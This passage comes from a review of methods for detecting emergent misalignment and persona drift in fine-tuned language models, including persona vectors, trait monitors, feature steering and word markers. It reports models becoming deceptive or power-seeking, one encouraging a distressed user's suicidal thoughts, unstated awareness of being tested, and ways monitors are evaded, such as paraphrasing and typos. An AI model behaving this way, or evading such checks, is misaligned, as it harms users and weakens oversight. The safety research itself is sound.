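Deception is similarly hard to find by counting words. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Relative to how much room it had to increase, deception rose more than any other behaviour for nine of the datasets. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers became noticeably more deceptive, yet gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions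 from Betley and colleagues.

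## How persona is measured from a model's activations

Word counts may not detect a model that gives dangerous advice in polite words, but the computations behind that advice could still differ from a careful model's. Developers with access to the model's parameters can examine those computations. The usual method is to find a direction in the activations that is associated with a trait, then measure how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations along it.

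### From activations to a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, several thousand of them even in a fairly small model. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. If prompts that bring out a trait tend to produce points in one region of the space, and prompts that bring out its opposite tend to produce points in another, the direction from the second region to the first represents the trait. When the trait is part of the character a model displays, researchers call this direction a persona vector.

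Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, describe each step in detail. For harmlessness, for example, they did the following:

1. They wrote five system prompts that express the trait, such as one telling the model to refuse requests that could cause harm. They wrote five more that oppose it, such as one telling the model to ignore safety and ethics.
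2. They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie, and recorded the activations in one layer. This gave 150 lists of numbers for each side.
3. They averaged each side, subtracted one average from the other and divided the result by its length:

d = (h₊ − h₋) ÷ ‖h₊ − h₋‖

h₊ and h₋ are the two averages, and the double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The division gives d a length of 1, so d records only a direction.

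4. To take a reading from a model, they gave it 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations into a single list h, and projected h onto the direction. This means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in d and adding up the products:

s = h · d

5. They subtracted the original model's reading from the fine-tuned model's:

Δs = s(fine-tuned) − s(original)

The direction always comes from the original model and stays fixed during training. Typical activations are about 80 times larger in some models than in others, so to compare models the researchers also divide Δs by the length of the original model's average activation.

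Nghiem and colleagues measure persona from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Other researchers average the activations over the tokens of the answer, so their measurements can partly reflect the words the model has chosen.

Measuring persona this way also requires choosing a layer. Nghiem and colleagues chose by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. They favoured layers where steering clearly changed how strongly the answers showed the trait but kept the text coherent.

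### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had only two activations. Prompts that ask for callousness give an average of (5, 6), and prompts that ask for kindness give (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is:

d = (3, 4) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

On neutral prompts, the original model averages (3, 3) and a fine-tuned version averages (4, 5). Their readings are:

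original: 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.2

fine-tuned: 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4

Fine-tuning raised the model's reading by 2.2. For scale, the average reading is 2.8 for the kind prompts and 7.8 for the callous ones. The model therefore moved from 28% to 72% of the way from the kind average to the callous one.

Suppose another fine-tuned version averages (7, 0). It has moved 5 units from the original, more than twice as far as the first version, but its reading is 7 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 4.2, the same as before training, because all its movement was at right angles to the callousness direction. It may have learned to write in Spanish, or become dishonest in a way that the callousness prompts didn't bring out.

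### Persona vectors and the judge behind them

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in its title and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). None of these is a dark triad trait, though evil comes close. After two open models were fine-tuned on various flawed datasets, the shift in their activations along each vector correlated at .76 to .97 with how strongly their answers showed the matching trait.

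These correlations are far higher than any between a word marker and a questionnaire, but here the criterion was a language model's score of the answers for each trait. Chen and colleagues used such scores to discard answers that didn't show the intended trait before computing a vector, and again to measure success after fine-tuning. If the judge model mistook rudeness for evil, the vector could reflect the same mistake and the correlation would still be high. People mostly agree with such judges about clear cases, but less is known about borderline ones.

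### What else a direction can contain

Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common and keeps every difference between them, including differences unrelated to the trait.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) extracted directions for many traits, including the dark tetrad, from the activations of 14 models. In one version, they asked each model whether a statement described it and filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer. Classifiers trained on these activations told a trait from its opposite perfectly in every model and layer. When the model's text was the statement itself, the classifiers were perfect in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues concluded that the perfect classifiers in the first version had benefited from the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

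The directions based on whole statements captured something about the traits. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards sadism midway through an essay about *Finding Nemo*, Nemo's father became a manipulator who enjoys others' suffering. But a model that writes about a sadistic character isn't necessarily cruel to its users, so even a direction that obviously changes the text could be measuring subject matter.

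Writing style can also contaminate a measurement of persona. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controlled for style by having Qwen 2.5 14B process the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and reduced them to a small set of shared directions. About 82% of this set lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style. The remaining 18% is more than 100 times the overlap expected by chance, so persona and style are different but not independent.

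Nadaf also tested whether the persona directions cause misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when the directions were removed from the activations throughout training. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the directions affect misbehaviour, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so they may represent more than character. These results all come from one model.

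### Monitoring seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether developers could use such readings as a warning of emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They used four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

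The researchers fine-tuned each model on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture with a few harmful requests. Every ten training steps, they saved a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and took the seven readings. GPT-4o judged each checkpoint's answers to standard questions, and they called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers GPT-4o could score were misaligned. For each model, they then fitted a formula that predicts the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven shifts.

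The main test used three new datasets, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. These produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the other 251 (2.0%). All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

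The researchers compared this with a single persona vector for evil, built in the manner of Chen and colleagues. It missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints, but 25.5% of the safe ones set off a false alarm. These headline figures come from different prediction methods, though, and the choice of method matters a lot:

| Prediction method | Seven traits: missed | Seven traits: false alarms | Evil vector: missed | Evil vector: false alarms |
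|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 3.7% | 25.5% |

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can use combinations of readings, such as low harmlessness together with high confidence. Ridge regression only adds up the weighted readings. With ridge regression, seven traits worked no better overall than one, so the extra traits seem to help mainly through their combinations. The random forest's 1.8% is the best of three results on the same test data, so the figure will probably be somewhat higher on a new dataset.

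The choice of traits mattered too. The random forest missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions, and 36.9% when it used seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and warmth. A monitor that tracked only the overall size of the change in activations missed 24.0%.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the judged behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. On average, the alarm came only 0.4 training steps early. The main benefit is that fewer answers need judging, because the developer can take readings at every checkpoint and have a judge read answers only after an alarm.

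### Drift from harmless training

Harmless fine-tuning also moves these readings. To measure how much, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then trained every model separately on the dangerous and the safe answers.

After training on dangerous answers, 7% to 26% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on safe ones. But in Llama and Qwen, the seven readings moved 72% and 65% as far after safe training as after dangerous training, so an alarm based on distance alone could easily have gone off after either kind. The random forest used the pattern of the seven shifts and did much better, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9% false alarms.

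In the earlier runs, a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the seven readings across fine-tuned models. Models that moved further along it became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Two Llama models moved almost equally far in this direction, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4% misaligned answers, while the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29%.

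Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the seven readings as separate measures of seven traits, because the directions overlap and the most useful ones differ from model to model. Directions for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism would probably present the same difficulty, since the three traits overlap in people, and questionnaires hardly separate them in models.

### When the calibration stops working

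The low error rates apply to models and training methods like those used to fit the monitor. Rewording the prompts that define the traits, without changing their meaning, raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%. The original experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the parameters instead, the monitor missed about 22% of checkpoints.

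Changing the model can reduce detection accuracy more. A random forest monitor fitted to the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it still missed 16.4% after the researchers refitted it on that model's data. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and refitting did not make it reliable.

Refitting requires examples of the same model going wrong, and producing them takes substantial resources. The monitor worked fairly well without any harmful-advice datasets in its calibration data, missing 7.6%. When the researchers also removed the extreme-sports data, leaving few examples of dangerous behaviour for most of the models, it missed 68%.

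### Distance from the usual assistant

Developers may not know in advance which bad trait to look for. *The Assistant Axis* measures something more general: how far a model has moved from its usual character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultant and ghost. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for the answers that passed. The axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the average for all the roles.

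In Gemma and Llama, "narcissist" was among the five roles least like the ordinary assistant, but so were "fool" and "hoarder", so low similarity to the assistant doesn't mean that a model has become dark. High similarity doesn't entirely rule out dark traits either. For Llama, the traits closest to the ordinary assistant included "strategic" and "diplomatic", which could also describe a Machiavellian with polite manners.

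The axis has been most useful for measuring persona drift during conversations. In one test, as Llama talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, it moved steadily away from its usual character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis reduced such behaviour.

### Amplifying dark triad features

A persona vector combines everything that differs between two sets of texts. To try to separate these differences, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They then label each feature, often with a language model's help, according to the texts that activate it most.

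Features make it easier to see what fine-tuning has changed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice about the same subjects. In all four model families or sizes they tried, features for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" personas became more active after harmful training, and features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the 200 features whose activity increased most had no apparent connection with alignment, and how much a feature's activity increased didn't predict whether amplifying it would cause misbehaviour.

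In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla amplified dark triad features in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose the features in two ways. First, they searched the labels for words such as "narcissistic" and took three features about threats, narcissism and Machiavellian ideas. Second, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of responses. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, write out a ranking of this kind for the Big Five:

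difference for feature i = activity with high-trait prompts − activity with low-trait prompts

Berg and Lulla's three highest-ranked features were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". Searching labels did not find any of them.

They gave each version of the model the SD3, a set of moral dilemmas and 12 short scenarios about matters such as taking credit for a team's work. The SD3 and scenario scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning darker answers:

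| Condition | SD3 | Scenarios | Accepted unjustified harm | Accepted harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features chosen by label, amplified | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Features chosen by contrast, amplified | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features chosen by contrast, reduced | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Told to be Machiavellian, no steering | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

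The scenario scores support Berg and Lulla's conclusion that features chosen by label change only what the model reports about itself, whereas features chosen by contrast also change its behaviour. A developer who monitored a feature just because it was labelled "narcissistic" might therefore be tracking only how the model describes itself.

The moral dilemma results fit this pattern less well, because the features chosen by label more than doubled the model's acceptance of harm. But reducing the dark features also raised it, so any disturbance to the activations may change the dilemma answers. Even the scenarios measured behaviour only in a limited sense, because the model just picked a number from 1 to 5 after a system prompt told it to complete a personality questionnaire.

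### Five trials and an enormous effect size

The paper gives the effect of the contrast features on the scenarios as d = 10.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) ÷ 0.073 ≈ 10.6

In psychology, an effect size of 0.8 already counts as large, but the standard deviation used to calculate it usually describes how much people differ from one another. Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times with the same model and the same 12 scenarios, so their standard deviation describes how much one model's answers vary when it repeats a test. Their effect sizes are therefore not directly comparable to those in psychology.

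The actual change was 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Narcissism scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points among the models that Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned on questionnaires. If scenario scores varied as much between models, d would be around 1. That would still be substantial, but more trials with the same model couldn't show whether the effect holds for other models or scenarios. Telling the model to be Machiavellian had an effect of d = 107 by the paper's method.

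### Why the deception result is weak

Amplifying the dark features didn't make the model more deceptive in either of the paper's tests. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have guarded against deception better than against callousness or exploitation.

One test was a game in which the model could lie to another player about which of two options paid better. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even when prompted to be deeply Machiavellian. It also sent the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs between the options. Since its message didn't depend on the payoffs, the model wasn't deciding whether to lie, and the game can't reveal much about its honesty.

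The other test used two of the 12 scenarios, one about letting a colleague take the blame for a mistake and one about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Steering left both at the minimum score of 1. This is better evidence because the scores could have risen. The Machiavellian prompt produced an average of 4.83 over the 12 scenarios, two points short of the maximum total, so it must have raised both deception scores to at least 3. Still, two questions are very few, and the features might affect lies the model tells in its own words.

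### Present limits

Despite these problems, developers have a growing reason to look inside their models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is concerned that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

Jack Lindsey wrote the update for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally. He gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

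*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into text. It trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Unlike a persona vector, this method doesn't require choosing a trait beforehand. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers found supporting evidence with other methods.

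However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is computing, so a description can sound plausible but be wrong. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

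## Word markers and activation measures compared

Measuring a model's activations is most useful when its answers don't reveal what fine-tuning changed. Kaplan found such a case by measuring both the answers and the activations of the same fine-tuned models. The study didn't count words or measure dark traits, but it gives some idea of when word markers could detect drift and when the answers would show no sign of it.

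### Training with known amounts of harmful advice

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Only Qwen can write out its reasoning in a separate phase before it answers. The share of training answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct ranged from zero to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The baseline was a model trained on correct answers only.

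The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. A larger Llama model classified each answer as declining the extra resource, seeking it or hedging. Only declining counted as aligned. The test measures a kind of self-interest that is narrower than any of the dark traits.

Every model answered every question twice, so the two batches could be compared as a null test. Batches from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama.

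Kaplan measured the activations with the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues. Power-seeking is the direction closest to this test. The table shows the change in aligned answers in percentage points, and the activation shift as a share of the shift after training on harmful answers only.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: aligned answers | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
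| Qwen, reasoning off: aligned answers | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen: activation shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama: aligned answers | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Llama: activation shift | not tested | not tested | 94% | not reported | 100% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the baseline (−1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −3.2 to 1.4). With reasoning off, the same model gave 30.4 points fewer aligned answers. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first.

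The activations matched the behaviour without reasoning. At 75% harmful data, both the activation shift and the drop in aligned answers had reached 71% of their full size. In Llama the two measures also moved together, but less closely. At 75% harmful data, the activation shift had reached 94% of its full size and the drop in aligned answers 61%. Some of that gap may be noise, because a second Llama model trained only on harmful answers drifted by 25 points instead of 31.

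### How reasoning hid the drift

A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after 256 tokens, the drift at 75% harmful data fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though it is less certain that the dots had any effect.

One possible explanation is that the training answers contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. The model's earlier safety training may also have more influence on the answer when the model reasons first. Reasoning also made every version of Qwen more aligned, including the baseline, which left less room for differences near the top of the scale. That can't explain the whole effect, since a gap of 30 points is much too large to disappear for this reason alone.

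Qwen doesn't seem to have concealed bad intentions. With 75% harmful data, its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

The activation readings are taken from the prompt, before any reasoning, so they don't predict what the model will say after it has reasoned. A shop whose model always reasons before answering might never see the drift. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and the shop's model would then behave differently. An outside tester who can switch reasoning off could detect much of the drift without access to the activations.

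The activations also responded to harmless training. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and training it on harmful advice instead added a further shift about half as large. Kaplan concludes that the readings are sensitive but not specific. However, training on correct advice also lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off, so part of the shift may reflect a real loss of caution.

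Repeating the training with a different random seed changed some readings by about 20% of their full shift, while choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. Error bars calculated from the prompts alone will therefore be far too narrow.

### What the results imply for word counts

Kaplan measured the text with a classifier that judged what each answer meant, so the study can't show directly how LIWC would have performed. At 75% harmful data with reasoning on, there was probably little difference for LIWC to detect. Ratings from a second judge, on a scale from 1 to 7, also showed almost no difference (0.02 points). Word counts could differ only if fine-tuning had changed the wording without changing the content, which would be poor evidence of a change in character.

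With reasoning off, the content changed a lot, but the marker words may not have. Consider two invented answers to a question about administrator access:

> No, I'd hand the access back once the job is finished.

> Yes, I'd keep the access, because it might be useful later.

The second is more self-interested, but neither contains any swearing, anger or insults.

For a rough calculation, suppose answers average 100 words, anger words make up 0.5% of them, and every word is an independent draw. Two batches of 180 answers give 36,000 words per model, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.05 percentage points. A drop of 30.4 points means about 109 of the 360 answers changed. If each of those gained one anger word, the rate would rise by 0.30 points, or nearly six standard errors. If only one in ten did, the rate would rise by 0.03 points, which is too small for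 the count to detect, although the classifier detects the change easily.

Combining many word categories into one score could hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged seven dispositions and found a drop of 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points.

The study's one simple count is how often Qwen used up its token limit before answering. The original model almost never did. The version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice on 40%. The count clearly separated the fine-tuned models from the original but hardly distinguished good training from bad, and word counts may well have the same problem.

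Other researchers could check this fairly easily. Kaplan offers them the text of most replies on request, so they could run LIWC on answers whose drift is already known.

### Three ways to measure drift

| | Word markers | LLM judges | Activation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Answers only | Answers and a judge model | The model's internal activations |
| Cost | Almost nothing once the answers exist | One or more judge calls per answer | Low per reading, but an alarm needs many labelled training runs |
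| Validation so far | Weak in people; none for dark traits in models | Good agreement with people on clear cases | Close agreement with judged misbehaviour in a few small open models |
| Response to harmless fine-tuning | Wording changes | Misalignment scores can rise | Readings can move a long way |
| Dependence on reasoning mode | Probably strong, but untested | Strong in Qwen | None if the reading comes before the reasoning |
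| Ease of gaming | Easy, by avoiding the listed words | Harder, but a judge can miss subtle harm | Hard through wording alone, though typos can disturb readings |
| Can a person inspect the reason for a score? | Yes, word by word | Partly, because explanations can be unreliable | Only with further analysis |

Activation measures take more work to set up than one might expect. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 training runs with 13 checkpoints each to fit an alarm for each model, and GPT-4o had to judge the answers from all 156 checkpoints. The alarm reduces the judging needed later, but fitting it still depends on these initial judgments.

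Harmless training affects all three kinds of measure. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on maths problems, then trained classifiers to distinguish the fine-tuned models' answers to general prompts from the original models' answers. Using only words and short strings of characters, the classifiers were right 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. These figures are for single answers and include very weak versions of the fine-tuning, so a comparison of several hundred answers would detect the change much more reliably.

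Judges have a similar weakness, since their ratings depend on the judge model and the scoring rules. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge rated 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. When they rescored one set of answers with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

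Such biases matter less in a before-and-after test. Kaplan points out that a judge's errors cancel if they are the same for both versions of the model, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same labels as GPT-4o when judging which of Nghiem and colleagues' 36 main test runs were dangerous.

### The case for and against word markers

Word markers work on any model whose answers a tester can read, including closed models, and their results are easy to check. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measures style with 24 features, such as headings and bullet points, that a program finds by matching exact strings or fixed patterns. Anyone who repeats the count on the same text gets the same number and can look up every match. If a model's swearing score doubles, its developer can read the matching sentences and may find that the model was quoting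 a customer.

Users can also keep a dictionary unchanged for as long as they want. A company that uses another firm's model as a judge may have to replace the model if that firm withdraws it, and the old and new scores may not be comparable.

However, exact repeatability improves precision only slightly. In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, inconsistency in the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance, so eliminating it would shrink the standard error by 1% to 8%. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, which affects word counts just as much.

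The main argument against word markers is that they may not measure the trait at all. Cerulli and colleagues found no LIWC category reliably related to a dark trait in people after correction, and nobody has shown that the markers work better in models. A judge can at least recognise dangerous advice that contains no unpleasant words.

Word markers are also easy to defeat. Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers while preserving their meaning. This reduced the accuracy of word-based classifiers in identifying which of eight models wrote an answer from 80% to 68%, and also removing formatting and punctuation reduced it to 54%. That is still far above the 12.5% expected by chance, but the classifiers could use up to 10,000 features. A dark-trait formula uses about half a dozen, and a developer could lower most of its scores by telling the model to be polite. Training models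 to score well on such a formula would probably make them more polite without improving their conduct.

Judges and activation measures could also fail against deliberate concealment. Neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested models that hide their drift on purpose.

### Activation directions also depend on labels

Activation measures depend on prompts that researchers wrote to express a trait, and often on a judge's ratings, so they can look more objective than they are.

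The method that Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose for the Big Five makes this dependence explicit. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and a judge scores both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They then measure how far the activations for a neutral prompt lie between the two extremes, and calculate:

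score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

If the judge's averages are 20 and 90 and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way up, the model scores 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48. If the judge rates everything 10 points too high, the model scores 58. Ma and colleagues report that their scores change much less than questionnaire scores when prompt wording changes. That stability is useful, but it doesn't rule out errors by the judge.

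Dark-trait features have a similar problem. *Exploitation Without Deception* acknowledges that choosing features by their labels may be circular, because a language model wrote the labels based on what activates each feature. Its alternative, contrasting a manipulative persona with a kind one, worked when the model wrote two or three sentences per answer, but not when it only agreed or disagreed with questionnaire statements. The resulting features may therefore partly reflect how the model writes a villain's speech.

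Research on lie detection shows that a measure can detect something other than what its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and some that their developers had presented as deception detectors had effectively learned to detect lies, although people can also deceive with true statements. Gupta and colleagues warn that deception probes may also react to role-play, villainous characters or negative sentiment. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that ordinary typos can shift activations enough to make probes fail while the model's answers stay essentially the same.

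Wang and colleagues partly avoided these problems by comparing activations before and after harmful fine-tuning instead of starting with a named trait. The comparison revealed a "toxic persona" feature that can help predict whether a model will become misaligned, though people still had to interpret the feature.

Agreement between a judge and an activation direction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the same judge was used to build the direction. Neither measure is independent proof that a model is narcissistic or psychopathic.

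### A fair head-to-head test

A fair comparison would apply all the measures to the same models and check them against a standard that none of the measures had helped to define. *Did you lie?* (2026) is a partial precedent. It used the same specially trained models to compare a judge that reads a model's reasoning, probes of its activations and a classifier based on its output probabilities, but it didn't include word markers.

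Researchers should start with several model families and fine-tune each in different ways. They would train some versions on rising shares of harmful advice, as in Kaplan's study, and others on matched harmless advice. Lulla and colleagues' questionnaire training, with longer answers, could produce versions aimed at each dark trait. The test should also include the rude but honest and charming but dishonest models, and researchers should repeat each kind of training with more than one random seed.

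Every model would then answer the same prompts with reasoning on and, where possible, off. Most prompts should leave the wording of the answer open. In the study by Modarres and colleagues, word-based classifiers identified the source of 96% of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 28% of rewritten texts.

The researchers would have to fix the word formulas, judge instructions, activation directions and alarm thresholds before seeing any outcomes. They should also give each method the same labelled examples to learn from. Otherwise they would be comparing a monitor calibrated on dozens of harmful models with a word formula written for hotel reviews. A fair comparison would include both the published formulas and word weights learned from the same models as the monitor. It would test every method on model families not used for calibration.

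The outcome should be what the models do later, in tasks that look like ordinary work. For example, a model could handle simulated refund requests for several weeks while the researchers record whether it gives the correct deadline, invents fees or opens customer files it doesn't need. The researchers can check these facts against the shop's records. If a judge scored the outcome instead, the comparison would favour that judge's earlier ratings and any activation measures calibrated on them. The tasks should also be hard to recognise as tests. Judges rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test.

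The researchers could set every method to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many harmful models each one misses. They should count models rather than answers, since a thousand answers from one model are still evidence about only one model. The number of harmful models therefore limits the precision of the comparison. If 50 models turned out to be harmful and a method missed five of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. A test of that size could distinguish a good method from a bad one, but it probably couldn't show which of two good methods is better.

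Another useful test would be whether word markers add anything to a judge. They might miss more harmful models overall but catch a few that the judge misses, in which case a developer could run both at almost no extra cost. Or they might mostly flag the rude, honest models, which would mainly create more false alarms to investigate.
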